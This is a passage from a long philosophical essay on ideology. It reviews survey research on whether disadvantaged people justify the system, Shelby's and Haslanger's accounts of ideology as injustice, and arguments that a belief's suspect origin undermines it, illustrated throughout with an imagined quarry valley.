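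Brandt's result refutes less than it may seem to, because a researcher needs the scores themselves, as well as the gap between groups, to find out whether the disadvantaged accept an order. If the owner's dinner guests and the quarrymen both give his rule an average of 5 out of 7 for fairness, the gap is zero. The quarrymen don't defend him more than his friends do, but they approve of him just as much, as the dominant ideology thesis predicts. If both groups gave him 2, the gap would still be zero, but neither group would approve. Trust in the police or the banks is also a poor measure of whether people think the distribution of property is fair.

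Later and more international data in *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries* (2020) point the same way. Brandt and colleagues asked 12,788 people, in 66 samples from 30 countries, to place themselves on a scale of social status. People who placed themselves higher saw the system as more legitimate, though the relationship varied. In other studies, people became more favourable to the system when experimenters told them they were richer than they had thought. Changing what people believe about their own position is therefore enough to change their opinion, as one would expect if interests shape ideas.

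The original effect may hold in a narrower form, in which people justify only the particular hierarchy that places them low. In a sample of 6,162 New Zealanders, people of Asian and Pacific descent, who had lower status than Europeans, thought relations between ethnic groups were fairer than Europeans did. But they supported the political system as a whole no more than Europeans did, and Māori supported it least. Some of the Asian and Pacific respondents may also have been comparing New Zealand with a country they had left, which Māori could not do.

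Low-status people may also endorse a society's ideals without thinking that it lives up to them. Zimmerman and Reyna (2013), in *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance*, found that Americans of every status endorsed such ideals more to promote an ideal system than to defend the actual one. Low-status people were more likely to notice the gap between the two, to be dissatisfied, and to favour policies that would reduce inequality. A worker who agrees on a questionnaire that hard work should be rewarded may be complaining that it isn't. Adorno's immanent critique depends on people who accept their society's ideals and can see that it fails to meet them.

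### An explanation from social identity

Many low-status people say that the system is fair, though less often than high-status people do. Jost attributes this to a separate motive to defend the system. In 2018 Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears argued in *Addressing Evidential and Theoretical Inconsistencies in System-Justification Theory* that the evidence for such a motive is mixed and that it isn't needed to explain why low-status people call the system fair. They started from social identity theory, which says that people get part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to.

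Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues (2023), in *A social identity model of system attitudes (SIMSA)*, develop eight explanations of why disadvantaged people might accept the order they live under, based on the needs to see the social world accurately and to belong to a group one can be proud of. Secretaries in a company may acknowledge that the directors rank above them because it is true. Quarrymen may call the owner fair so that outsiders won't think them bitter. They may compare themselves with farm labourers, who earn even less, or with the owner on something other than rank or pay, such as honesty. They may expect quarrymen to rise in time, or take pride in the valley as a whole, owner included. They may also be following the norms of their own group, or reducing dissonance.

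Jost expects people with strong ties to a disadvantaged group to support the system less, because loyalty to the group conflicts with the motive to defend the system. Most of Rubin and colleagues' explanations predict that they will support it more. In a study of 590 African Americans in Newark and Cleveland who had experience of a criminal case, those who found their neighbourhood more close-knit also thought the law, the police and the courts more legitimate. Someone one standard deviation higher on the neighbourhood measure scored about 0.22 standard deviations higher on the legitimacy measure.

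This is a modest association, and feeling that one's neighbours stick together is not quite the same as identifying with African Americans. In Brandt's more direct data from 30 countries, people who placed themselves low in society thought the system more legitimate if they identified more strongly with their class. *Further evidence that system justification amongst the disadvantaged* (Owuamalam, Caricati and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar relationship for identification with a wider group, as when African American women identify with Americans in general.

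These correlations count against Jost's prediction, though they do not show that identity causes approval. Rubin and colleagues' theory is also hard to refute, because it offers eight routes to the same result. On the route through accuracy, for instance, loyalty to the low-status group should weaken support for the system. Unless researchers specify beforehand which route applies, they could explain either a positive or a negative correlation. Rubin and colleagues say their theory is simpler than Jost's because it has only two motives, but they grant that a large body of results also fits his.

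Jost and four colleagues replied in 2023. According to Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues (2023), in *Social identity explanations of system justification*, Jost's group accused the social identity model of treating ideology as unimportant and of being fatalistic about change. Jost's group also argued that five of the eight explanations assume what they should explain, since they apply only where people already regard the hierarchy as stable and legitimate. Rubin and colleagues answer that Jost's theory also begins with existing social arrangements, and that their model predicts people will seek change when they see an opportunity.

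Jost has the stronger argument about what the model assumes. An arrangement can exist without people thinking it rightful, and a theory meant to explain why the quarrymen think the owner's rule is fair cannot assume that they already think so. A theory that does assume this may still explain why some of them hold the view more firmly than others, which is what most surveys measure.

The two sides also differ over whether such beliefs can be false. Rubin and colleagues write that what is true for one group, such as conservatives, may be false for another, although they accept that people can justify a system inaccurately. On this view a critic can say that the quarrymen disagree with a wider consensus, but it is hard to see how she could say that the consensus is wrong. Jost and Jost (2023), in *Moral Realism and the Search for Ideological Truth*, insist that some ideologies are closer to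 the truth than others. The quarry's ledgers can be used to check a belief about what it can pay, which supports Jost and Jost on beliefs of that kind, but a survey cannot support either side on whether obedience is a virtue.

Jost and Jost agree that people's interests explain many distorted beliefs but deny that they explain all of them. Their counterexamples include workers who vote conservative, women who endorse sexist beliefs, and the many people who defended slavery without owning slaves. These cases need explaining, but group interest and a motive to defend the system are not the only possible explanations. A man who owned no slaves might have defended slavery because he hoped to buy some, or because he was taught to in church.

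### Where the question stands

The two sides of the dispute have moved closer over two published debates, in 2019 and 2023. Rubin and colleagues accept that some disadvantaged people defend the system that disadvantages them. They report that Jost and colleagues now concede that group loyalty explains some of these cases. Researchers still need to find cases that only a motive separate from group loyalty can explain. Research around New Zealand's 2023 general election may have found some. Support for the system mostly followed people's own interests, as the social identity model predicts. But among disadvantaged voters whose side had lost, a sense that the system was under threat explained continuing support better than optimism about the future did.

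Nobody has shown that the disadvantaged generally defend the system more than the advantaged do, and the largest tests count against this claim. Yet many disadvantaged people do approve of the system, and no one has established how many are sincere. Surveys can reach 150,000 people, but frightened respondents may tell an interviewer what they would tell their foreman. Scott could compare what the same people said in different company, but only in one village. Gaventa could trace decades of defeat, but had to infer what people had come to believe. Experiments can test the effect of changing one thing, but an afternoon in a laboratory is short compared with a childhood in the valley Gaventa studied.

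None of these methods shows that a belief exists *because* it serves the powerful. Suppose a researcher finds that seven quarrymen in ten sincerely think the owner's rule is fair. They may think so because he dismissed every schoolmaster who taught otherwise, because a chapel older than the quarry taught patience, because the belief comforts them, or because his rule is better than what their grandparents had. They would give the same answers on a questionnaire in all four cases.

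She would have to find out what happens to the belief when it stops being useful to the owner, or when someone else takes over the school. Studies of changes in schooling and broadcasting come closer to showing this, because the researcher knows who wanted people to hold the belief and when they began to teach it. In the valley, she might wait until the quarry closed and see whether the schoolmaster still taught gratitude, and to whom.

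## Shelby and Haslanger on ideology as injustice, 2003 to 2025

Researchers find it very hard to show that a belief exists because it serves the powerful. Tommie Shelby and Sally Haslanger, two American philosophers who helped to bring the theory of ideology back into English-language philosophy, call a way of thinking ideological if it has gone wrong in some way and helps to create or maintain injustice. On this definition, a critic doesn't have to prove why the belief exists. But the critic must first know which arrangements are unjust, and several objections to Shelby and Haslanger concern how anyone could know that.

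### Racism as a set of beliefs

Shelby set out his account in a 2003 article on racism, which McKeever's *Ideology and Intersectionality* discusses at length. Like Geuss, Shelby begins with a form of consciousness, which he defines as a set of beliefs that many people in a group hold and know that others hold. The beliefs seem to fit together, shape how people see themselves, and have a large effect on how people and institutions act. Liberalism is a form of consciousness in this sense, so the term implies no criticism. Shelby then adds one requirement for each of Geuss's three kinds of criticism.

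On Shelby's account, ideological beliefs must have some cognitive defect, though they need not be false. His example is the belief that most Black women who receive welfare are poor because they are lazy, irresponsible and promiscuous. People who believe this ignore bad schools, poor housing and a lack of jobs, and may then take the behaviour of some women as proof. Shelby thinks people could not coordinate their actions so well through beliefs that were simply false, so he looks for half-truths, hasty generalisations and neglected facts. McKeever objects that this concedes too much to the racist, because the belief about welfare is just false. McKeever is right about the example, but Shelby's list is still useful for statements that are accurate. For instance, a newspaper that reports every theft by a quarryman and none by a foreman can mislead its readers even if each report is true.

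For Shelby, people must also hold the beliefs with a false consciousness, which he understands much as Engels did. They think the evidence convinced them, when the main cause was a motive they have not noticed, such as a need for self-esteem or a guilty conscience. This would explain how a poor white worker can despise his Black neighbours for their poverty when he went to the same bad schools, without supposing that he is stupid. Oddly, though, if a doctor in 1900 honestly believed that some races were less intelligent because all his textbooks said so, the belief would not be ideological in him, since he had no hidden motive, although his patients would suffer just as much from it. Shelby's 2014 definition does not mention false consciousness, and Haslanger (2017), in *Racism, Ideology, and Social Movements*, thinks he seems to have dropped the requirement.

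Finally, the beliefs must help to establish or stabilise oppression, and their defects must be the reason they do. For example, the claim that the quarry cannot pay more keeps the men quiet because it hides the profits. Gilabert's definition does not connect the defects to the oppression in this way. Shelby expects that oppression would become less stable, other things being equal, if people widely recognised an ideology's defects, though he notes that economic conditions, control of the media or a badly organised movement may prevent this.

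Rosen's main argument does not apply to Shelby's account, because Shelby claims only that racist beliefs help to preserve oppression, not that they exist in order to preserve it. A critic can show that they help without finding Elster's feedback loop. Shelby thinks people accept these beliefs because of motives they do not notice in themselves.

According to Aytac and Rossi (2022), in *Ideology Critique without Morality*, Shelby also holds that a critic must identify the oppression first in order to know which forms of consciousness to criticise. People exaggerate and overgeneralise about many things, such as football and diets, so a critic who began with cognitive defects would have too many to examine. Shelby identifies oppression using a theory of justice like the philosopher John Rawls's, which covers such things as basic liberties, education, jobs and the rule of law. A critic can therefore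 use the ledgers to show that the men are mistaken about wages, but she needs an argument about justice before she can call the mistake ideological.

### From beliefs to practices

Haslanger agrees with Shelby that ideology misleads people and supports injustice, but she doubts that it consists mainly of beliefs. If racist beliefs explain why racial inequality lasts, we still need to explain why the beliefs last. Part of her answer is that people see toxic waste in poor Black neighbourhoods and good schools in white suburbs, and learn from this what different races supposedly deserve.

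She has other reasons for her doubt. A ruling elite may organise a society around its own creed while the masses take part for different reasons. People may also change their justifications for a practice but keep the practice. Two people who argue over whether a girl's behaviour is slutty have opposite beliefs, but both accept that girls can be sorted in this way. People also act on assumptions they reject. In a 2021 lecture that McKeever quotes, Haslanger says she knows that women are supposed to defer to their male peers, and that she disagrees but sometimes defers anyway.

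Suppose the quarrymen take off their caps to the owner. One thinks the owner deserves it, another is afraid, and a third does it because his father did. On Shelby's account the critic would look for a belief the men share, while on Haslanger's she would study the custom. The two accounts therefore call for different evidence. A survey that found few sincere believers among the disadvantaged would count against the dominant ideology thesis, but not against Haslanger, who expects people to keep unjust practices going without believing in them.

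Haslanger calls what guides such practices a *cultural technē*, from the Greek word for craft or skill. It is the stock of shared meanings, concepts, symbols, scripts and habits of interpretation that people use to act together. In a classroom, for example, a blackboard and a desk mark the front, and pupils and teachers know what to do there. People treat an ear of corn differently depending on whether it is food, goods for sale or a religious symbol, and how they treat it can in turn change its meaning. If a company pays farmers well for corn to make into fuel, the farmers may come to think of corn as something to sell, and start growing it differently.

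A cultural technē and the material world therefore affect each other in a loop, and a critic can try to change either. In *Overcoming Injustice*, an interview published in 2025 that followed her 2023 lectures in Berlin, Haslanger explains this to Striewski using the example of food. People develop a taste for what they can grow, and then expect to have it. If a crop comes to need too much water, one can change what shops sell, which will nudge people's tastes, or encourage new tastes, which will reduce demand for the crop.

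Because Haslanger emphasizes practices, she treats racism as the network of practices that a racist technē guides, such as residential segregation, biased hiring and police brutality. In her strict sense, the ideology is the technē, not racism itself. She compares explaining racial inequality by ideology alone to explaining a room's steady temperature by the thermostat setting without mentioning the heating.

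As the comparison suggests, Haslanger thinks a society corrects departures from its racial hierarchy. In the United States, legal segregation followed slavery, and mass imprisonment and poor, isolated neighbourhoods followed segregation. Rosen would ask what does the correcting. The sequence shows that the inequality lasted, but people with wealth and votes may just have defended their advantages each time. A single feedback loop is easier to check. For example, a town might spend little on a school, see its pupils do badly, and then take their results as a reason to spend little. A researcher can look for evidence of each step.

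Haslanger also thinks that reasoned debate is not always enough to disrupt an ideology. Someone who has promised to drive a friend to the airport does not reconsider because he is tired that morning, since taking part in promising means setting such reasons aside. Likewise, a quarryman who takes off his cap is following a custom, not weighing arguments that a critic could answer. He might notice the custom only after working in a quarry where nobody follows it.

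Kirun Sankaran would add that a person may notice that a practice is unjust and still be unable to stop taking part in it alone, and Haslanger agrees. She tells Striewski that she became a vegetarian in 1970, when hosts did not know how to accommodate vegetarians, and found it very difficult to resist a practice by herself.

### A school where crop-tops are cute

If practices help determine what is true, a belief can be accurate and still be part of an injustice. Haslanger's *But Mom, Crop-Tops Are Cute!* (2007) describes an imagined girl of about twelve who wants money for a crop-top. Her parents say crop-tops are too revealing. She replies that everyone knows they are cute and that she does not want to be a dork. Her parents answer that crop-tops are not cute and that she will not be a dork in her track suit.

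The daughter seems to be right about her school. The pupils decide who is cute and who is a dork by how they treat one another, so a girl in a track suit is a dork if they treat her as one. This is more than a matter of taste, like a preference for one kind of food, because the parents are trying to criticise something and their daughter will be left out if she ignores it.

Haslanger finds a puzzle here. It is true that girls in crop-tops are cute, so the daughter should believe it. But she and her classmates make it true by believing it, and it would be better if it were not true, so she should not believe it. One could reply that the first "should" concerns evidence and the second concerns morality. Haslanger thinks this reply is not enough, because people cannot choose their beliefs for moral reasons. If the parents threatened to halve the daughter's allowance unless she gave up the belief,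 she could only look for better arguments or lie.

She also thinks something is wrong with the division into cute girls and dorks itself. If the daughter had said that the girls in track suits were all on the track team, her parents would have had no reason to object to distinguishing team members from other girls, but they do object to sorting girls by whether they will wear revealing clothes.

To explain how both sides can be right, Haslanger borrows an idea from the philosopher John MacFarlane. When Fred says that the oatmeal is yummy and Ginger says it is not, they contradict each other, but Fred's claim may be true by his standards of taste and false by hers. For cuteness, Haslanger replaces personal taste with a *social milieu*, the set of practices and meanings a person lives within. The claim about crop-tops is then true when judged from the school's milieu and false when judged from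 the parents'.

A reader can accept her main point without this theory of truth. The parents could grant that girls in crop-tops count as cute at school, but say that counting as cute is bad. Haslanger says that parents who argue this way reject the framework, and she imagines radical parents who use the words only in scare quotes because they fear strengthening the division.

She argues that the framework is bad because it sexualises twelve-year-olds and pushes heavier girls further to the margins. She also cites experiments in which girls did worse on mathematics tests after something such as very feminine clothing reminded them of their sex. Later attempts to replicate such experiments have often found little or no effect, but her other two reasons do not depend on this evidence.

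The example helps explain how to criticize values, which a critic cannot check against the ledgers. Suppose the quarrymen call a man "a good hand" only if he never asks what the slate sells for. By their usage, it is true that a man who asks is not a good hand, so telling them it is false would be as useless as the parents' reply. The critic can say instead that the valley should not judge men this way, because the phrase teaches them not to ask about the money they earn for someone else.

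### Judging a technē by its effects

In *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*, Haslanger (2021) calls an ideology a cultural technē "gone wrong". People could not coordinate without a cultural technē, and one can be perfectly good. An ideology, however, may keep people from recognising or creating things of value, or may organise them in unjust ways. Academic customs might do the first if they led scholars to ignore knowledge because of who had it.

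This test concerns what a technē does in a particular place, so a technē can be ideological without a bad origin. Suppose a kindly schoolmaster brought the lesson on gratitude to the valley, and nobody taught it for the owner's sake. The lesson is still ideological if it now leads families to accept evictions without complaint. A bad origin is also not enough to make a technē ideological. The owner may have introduced the geology class entirely for his own profit, but the class is not ideological if it teaches the men to read a rock face and leads to no injustice, even if he continues to benefit from it.

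The same idea may also be ideological in one place and harmless in another. In an example from Haslanger, a city has money for six public swimming pools. Most of its people live in crowded housing projects in the southeast, while wealthy families in the north have pools in their gardens. Equal shares are usually a good idea, but spacing the pools evenly across the map would be unjust here, even if nobody had a bad motive.

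So serving the powerful is not enough to discredit a value. The critic has to show, using both facts and a moral judgement, that the value does an injustice or hides something worth having. Knowing how the value spread may help her understand it, but it is no longer part of the case against it.

McKeever lists what recent philosophers have called ideology, from National Socialism to analytic political philosophy and the belief about crop-tops, and wonders whether these have enough in common for one theory. He admits this is a weak argument, since philosophers disagree about most interesting concepts. But identifying ideology by its effects does make the category very large. A critic who calls both a school fashion and a racist state ideological still has to say how much harm each does.

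### How the critic could know

Haslanger thinks a critic needs only to recognise particular injustices, not to have a theory of justice. People know without a theory that slavery and rape are wrong, and philosophers use such judgements to test their theories. She assumes that there are moral truths but takes no position on what kind of facts they are.

Haslanger gives special weight to the people who live with a practice. In a 2017 essay that Aytac and Rossi quote, she writes that those whom it directly affects probably have better access to the morally relevant facts. A quarryman's wife, unlike the owner, knows what it is like to wait for the rent collector. But by 2021 Haslanger stresses that people can know a practice thoroughly without seeing what is wrong with it or what would be better. They may be proud of doing it well, and those it harms often disagree about it. Bringing more kinds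 of people into a discussion adds to what the group knows, but the group may still describe everything in the ideology's terms.

People therefore sometimes need new terms. In *consciousness raising*, a practice that feminist groups developed, people compare their experiences and come to see them differently. Suppose each wife on a street believes she is bad at managing money. The wives compare their rent books and find that the rent has gone up after every rise in wages. Each had called her problem bad housekeeping, but now they call it taking the wages back. Haslanger describes such a change as a paradigm shift, because the new view does not simply follow from the moral ideas people already had.

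It can also go wrong. In 1974 a newspaper reported that the American Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, had met television executives to discuss the world issues he thought deserved their attention. Someone who was there called it a consciousness-raising session. Haslanger holds that consciousness raising gives people a warranted criticism only under certain conditions. Her 2007 essay and 2021 chapter contain these requirements, of which the first three come from the essay:

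- The critic and the people she addresses share some common ground of facts, standards of evidence or ways of living, and her claim is true when judged from it.
- Nobody has used coercion to produce that common ground.
- The common ground takes account of the information that each side has.
- The criticism comes from a process of inquiry that reaches beyond one person, or one group of people in similar positions, since knowledge of a society is spread among its members.
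- The inquiry does not take anyone's report of their experience at face value.

A criticism that meets such requirements does not end the argument. In 2007 Haslanger said that it calls for a response. In 2021 she said that a warranted criticism gives people a claim on others, though other claims may outweigh it. She offered the conditions on common ground tentatively, and warned that very ideal conditions would make real criticism impossible. She also acknowledged that sharing common ground does not show which side is right. If a daughter wanted to take a girl to the school dance and her parents objected, Haslanger's sympathies would be with the daughter.

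Stahl (2014), in *Criticizing Social Reality from Within*, doubts that the absence of coercion proves much, because many ideologies support oppression by making violence unnecessary. He suggests that the critic ask how far the rules of a conversation let people change its terms. Two groups may both sort people by race. In one, speakers can object that someone has been assigned the wrong race, but not that people shouldn't be described by race at all. In the other, everyone accepts that some observations would be a good reason to drop the category. Stahl thinks the first is the clearer case of ideology.

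His test fits the school case. If a girl who asks why anyone has to be cute or a dork counts as a dork for asking, the vocabulary is shielded from challenge. But some harmless vocabularies are just as closed. A blasting crew, for example, is safer because nobody may propose a new warning signal during the work. So the critic still needs to know whether a closed vocabulary does any harm.

Stahl also worried that Haslanger gave too much weight to what individuals understand. If one woman learns that a word such as "woman" really marks a position in a social hierarchy, but everyone else keeps using it as before, she and her neighbours will misunderstand each other. The group has to change how it uses the word. Haslanger's turn to practices largely answers this worry, since by 2017 she was arguing that social justice requires changing culture as well as individual attitudes.

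Haslanger now thinks such a change might begin with co-design, a method she describes in the interview with Striewski. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology uses it with local organisations. People describe a problem to the group in their own words, and the group looks for the values and choices in their stories. They ask when the problem arises and what was missing, plan something they can do, try it, criticise it and start again. Haslanger thinks this helps people examine the meanings in their own practices and see that their problems are partly structural.

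Trying out a plan tests whether it works. If the wives set up a shared rent fund and it runs out in a month, they will know the plan failed. The trial is a weaker test of the belief that the rent was unjust, because a fund can work even if the rent was fair. The people who run the workshops also choose the steps, so Geuss's question about the critic's evening class applies to them too.

### If the movement is wrong

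People who learn about injustice from a social movement may also learn its errors. Aytac and Rossi imagine an anti-racist movement that an elite has captured. Its members overestimate how far moral wrongs against a race account for unjust social structures, and underestimate oppression based on class or gender. A critic who starts from their moral knowledge will inherit the distortion, so Aytac and Rossi think she should examine that knowledge. Members of a movement also disagree with each other. Liberal and radical feminists each think their own side is more emancipatory, and a theorist who takes her lead from feminism must either ignore the dispute or decide it.

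Haslanger partly answers this in the 2021 chapter. She says that the oppressed will not easily agree, that taking anyone's situated knowledge at face value is not enough, and that not every raised consciousness is warranted. A movement's claims are then evidence for the critic to test. But much depends on the conditions of warrant. Both kinds of feminist can meet without coercion, share much common ground and listen to one another's information, and still disagree.

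Aytac and Rossi also argue that if moral truths are widely known, the critic does not need to make moral claims. Suppose a socialist wants to convince people that wage labour is exploitative. If they already believe that exploitation is wrong, she only needs to show them how wage labour works, and they will draw the moral conclusion themselves. If she insists on drawing it for them, she seems to distrust the ordinary people whose experience she relies on.

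This assumes that a general principle and the facts are enough to reach a particular judgement. But two quarrymen may both believe that exploitation is wrong, read the same ledgers, and disagree about whether the owner's profit is exploitation or a fair return on his risk. They need a moral argument to settle the question, and the critic may have one. Haslanger also does not rely mainly on general principles. She thinks people can often tell that a practice is unjust before they know which principle it violates.

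Two further replies on Haslanger's behalf start from her claim that shared ideas help to make social reality. The first is that a concept that shapes reality does not misdescribe it, so critics may need morality to decide which concepts people should have. The second is that if shared beliefs can make themselves true, a critic who looks only for falsehood will miss them. Aytac and Rossi answer that a critic can object to how people came by an idea, even when it is true. They cite Carole Pateman's historical argument that social contract theorists and male politicians treated the private sphere as politically irrelevant, which protected men's power over women at home. In their view, evidence that men spread this idea to justify their own position discredits it, so critics need not assume that patriarchy is unjust.

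That answer fits Pateman's case better than the crop-top case. The daughter learned what is cute by watching her classmates, which is a reliable way to find out. On Aytac and Rossi's grounds, a critic can object to the fashion only if she can trace it to somebody whose power it justifies. They could reply that without such a link the fashion is not a case of ideology. The parents could still object to it on moral grounds.

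### One ideology or several

Shelby and Haslanger agree that ideology helps to maintain oppression, and McKeever's main challenge is to this claim. He starts from *intersectionality*, a theory he traces to a 1989 article by Kimberlé Crenshaw. It holds that the oppression of someone in two disadvantaged groups is not simply the sum of two oppressions. A Black woman, for example, may face more than what she faces as a Black person plus what she faces as a woman. McKeever argues that if racist ideology maintains racist oppression and sexist ideology maintains sexist oppression, the two together still do not explain this additional oppression. He concludes that philosophers must stop thinking of ideologies as separate collections of ideas.

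In her conversation with Striewski, Haslanger takes a position that would suit McKeever's conclusion, though she does not mention him. She thinks a society is one complex system whose parts include schools, transport, hospitals and laws. Class, gender and race matter in every part, so she does not like to assign capitalism to the economy and patriarchy to the family. She rejects the view, which Striewski attributes to the philosopher Nancy Fraser, that capitalism, patriarchy and white supremacy are distinct systems that have become entangled.

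If there is one system, there need not be anything left over to explain. But Haslanger then has more to explain in answering a question she takes from the philosopher Robin Celikates, about what unites so many different biases, stereotypes and habits in one ideology. A critic who cannot answer it may end up calling the whole culture ideological, which would not help her decide what to change.

She may not have to choose between one ideology and a separate one for every group. Shelby's own example of racist ideology was already a belief about Black women in particular. And two causes can have a joint effect that neither would have alone. Suppose the valley has a rule that only people who work at the quarry may rent a house, and a custom that only men work at the quarry. When a quarryman dies, his widow loses her home. She could keep it if the quarry would hire her, or if anyone could rent.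 A critic who studied how the valley treats its workers, and then how it treats its women, could describe both the rule and the custom correctly and still not notice that together they make widows lose their homes.

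## When a suspect origin undermines a belief or a value

Haslanger can criticise a value without knowing its history, because she looks at what it does to people now. But a quarryman who learns that the owner paid for his schoolbook usually feels that he has found out something about obedience, as well as something about the owner. His reasoning might go like this, where V is the belief or value and P is the process that gave it to people:

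1. People hold V because of P.
2. P promotes V whether or not V is correct.
3. These people have no independent support for V.
4. So they are not justified in holding V.

Power is not part of the steps, but it is evidence for the claim that P promotes V whether or not V is correct. An owner who profits from a lesson has a motive to have it taught even if it is wrong. His profit does not prove the claim, though, since he also profits from the geology class, and what it teaches is sound.

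A critic who argues this way has to show that the school would have taught obedience even if obedience were no virtue. She can do this without showing that societies produce the beliefs they need, which was the claim Rosen rejected.

Her opponents can attack any of the steps. Scott's Malaysian villagers are a reason to doubt that the poor hold V at all. Kogelmann grants that they hold it but denies that the newspaper is the cause, arguing that readers must already have been inclined to like the message. An editor who says he would lose his readers if he printed falsehoods denies that the process ignores the truth. The clerk who has read the ledgers has independent support.

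Philosophers have argued more about whether the conclusion follows from the other three claims. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with his belief that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it, so "you just believe that because" is not a criticism until somebody says what is wrong with the cause. White doubts that facts about a belief's causes can discredit it except by showing that the believer's evidence is poor.

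Leiter is more sympathetic to the accusation in *The Hermeneutics of Suspicion* (2004). The phrase "hermeneutics of suspicion", associated with the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, refers to how Marx, Nietzsche and Freud looked behind what people consciously think. Leiter reads all three as naturalists who explained conscious life by its real causes. He holds that such an explanation also helps to criticize what people believe, because a belief is suspect if a person came to it in the wrong way.

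Suppose a quarryman happens to look at the clock over the quarry office at exactly five, and the clock stopped at five yesterday. His belief about the time is true, and he seems to have a good reason for it. Most people would still say that he does not know the time, because the clock would have shown five at any hour. White can agree, since whether the clock has stopped affects the quality of the evidence. The critic of the schoolbook has to show that the school is like the stopped clock, in that it would have taught the same thing whether or not it was true.

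### Learning that a reason is worthless

A ledger that records large profits is evidence that the quarry can pay more. The owner's letter to his editor is evidence only that the newspaper gives no reason to believe the quarry can't. The philosopher John Pollock called the first kind of evidence a *rebutting* defeater and the second an *undercutting* defeater. People easily confuse them because both make a person less confident in a belief.

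Suppose an outsider thinks an employer's rule over his valley is equally likely to be fair or unfair, and then hears that the people there accept it. Where the press is free, people accept his rule with probability 0.8 if it is fair and 0.2 if it is unfair. Where he controls the press, they accept it with probability 0.9 either way. Where he controls the press only partly, they accept it with probability 0.9 if it is fair and 0.6 if it is unfair. The table shows 100 imagined valleys for each kind of press, half of them with fair employers, and its last row covers partial control.

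| Press | Fair valleys that accept | Unfair valleys that accept | Chance that an accepting valley is fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Controlled | 45 | 45 | 50% |
| Partly controlled | 45 | 30 | 60% |

If the press is free, the people's acceptance of the rule should raise her confidence that it is fair from 50 to 80 percent. If the press is controlled, their acceptance should leave her at 50. If she first believes the press is free and then learns from the letter that it is controlled, she should go back to 50. A critic who tells her to drop to 20 is mistaken, because she has lost a reason to think the rule is fair but has no new evidence that it is unfair.

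The row for partial control is probably the most realistic. Few newspapers print stories that have no connection to the truth, and most propagandists find it easier to praise a decent employer than a cruel one. The claim that P promotes V "whether or not V is correct" is therefore usually only partly true, and people lose their justification to the same degree.

Where the press is controlled, dissent can be much better evidence than assent. Suppose people there accept a fair rule with probability 0.99 and an unfair one with probability 0.9. If 500 valleys have a fair rule and 500 have an unfair one, 495 of the first group and 450 of the second will accept it. Hearing that a valley accepts its rule should therefore raise the outsider's confidence that the rule is fair only from 50 to 52 percent. But only 5 valleys with a fair rule will reject it, while 50 with an unfair rule will, so hearing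 that a valley rejects its rule should lower her confidence to 9 percent.

The employer's control of the press can also be evidence against him. Suppose 60 percent of unfair employers take over the local newspaper and 30 percent of fair ones do. If half of 100 valleys have fair employers, 30 valleys have an unfair employer who controls the newspaper and 15 have a fair one who does. Learning about the control should therefore lower the outsider's confidence that the employer is fair from 50 percent to 33. An origin can thus make a claim less likely to be true if people mostly bother to spread such claims when they are false. To show this, the critic needs to know how other employers behave. She can't learn that from the owner's letter alone, and a fair man might buy the newspaper in a small valley because nobody else would pay for one.

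If the outsider is 90 percent confident that the rule is fair because she has read the ledgers and the leases, learning that the newspaper is worthless doesn't change her confidence. But support has to be independent of the process, and people often misjudge whether it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes police who believe that Black motorists are more likely to carry drugs, and so search more of them. The searches lead to more arrests, which the police cite as evidence. The arrest figures are accurate, but they aren't independent of the belief, which led to the extra searches.

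### Was he justified before he found out?

Unlike the outsider, who can go back to the opinion she held before she heard what the villagers thought, a quarryman who grew up in the valley has no earlier opinion. The school that told him the owner is fair may also have taught him what "fair" means.

It is unclear whether anything was wrong with his belief before he saw the letter. He had read what was available and had no reason to be suspicious. *Internalists* think justification depends on what the believer can tell from his own point of view, so they would say his belief was justified until he saw the letter. *Externalists* think justification can depend on facts he doesn't know, such as whether the newspaper is reliable, and would say his belief was never justified.

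The philosopher Amia Srinivasan argues for externalism in *Radical Externalism* (2020), using cases of distorted belief. In one, Radha, a woman in rural India whose husband regularly beats her, believes that she deserves it. The people around her believe it too, and when she thinks it over, the belief fits with everything else she has learned. Srinivasan judges that Radha's belief is unjustified. Externalists can explain why, since she got the belief from an ideology that does not tend to produce true beliefs on the subject. Internalists have trouble finding a fault in it, because she reasoned well from what she had learned.

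An internalist could reply that the belief seems unjustified to readers because it is false and terrible, and because others wronged her by teaching it to her. He can still insist that she made the best use of her evidence. But the externalist's verdict fits better with what critics of ideology usually mean. They think they are pointing out a fault the belief already has, whereas on the internalist view the quarryman's belief has no fault until the critic shows him the letter.

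Externalism can also defend people's beliefs against a critic. In another of Srinivasan's cases, Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner at the home of a white friend. The friend's father is polite, yet she leaves convinced that he is racist, though she can't say why. He is in fact racist, and she has picked up small cues without noticing them. On an externalist view, her belief is justified because her sense of such things is reliable. A quarryman who feels that the foreman despises him may likewise be justified, even if he loses every argument about it.

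But externalism gives people little help in finding out which case they are in. The owner's son thinks he learned about fairness at an excellent school, so he can say he was lucky in his upbringing. In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), Srinivasan considers this answer to worries about where beliefs come from. If his school really was reliable, externalists must say he is justified and was lucky. But someone from a bad school can say the same just as confidently, so other people have no reason to be persuaded when either says it.

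### When nothing else decides

The third step is the claim that nothing else settles the question, which is Rosen's condition for taking origins into account. He thinks this often happens in philosophy. After philosophers have drawn the distinctions and removed the contradictions, two or more positions may remain that are coherent and fit the known facts. People can still look for what John Stuart Mill called "considerations capable of determining the intellect", and Rosen thinks history can supply some of them.

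The critic's case is strongest where history shows that people adopted an idea because it consoled them, since people understand fairly well how consolation works. According to *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”*, a study of how people judge such explanations, Nichols (2014) uses *process debunking* to mean rejecting a belief because a defective process, such as wishful thinking, produced it. A man who wishes the owner were kind will tend to believe it whether or not it is true.

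History also has a milder use, since, as Rosen points out, people notice their own assumptions when they study thinkers who did not share them. A quarryman who reads that his great-grandfathers grazed sheep on common land may realise he had assumed that somebody must own the mountain. He has no reason yet to think the assumption wrong, but he can now question it.

Each side of a dispute can usually find something discreditable in the other's history. Rosen thinks the idea of a self-maintaining society consoled people, and Finlayson thinks Rosen's own approach suits capitalism. If each is right about the other, the suspicions roughly cancel out, and readers have to judge the arguments themselves.

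### Does the argument discredit everything?

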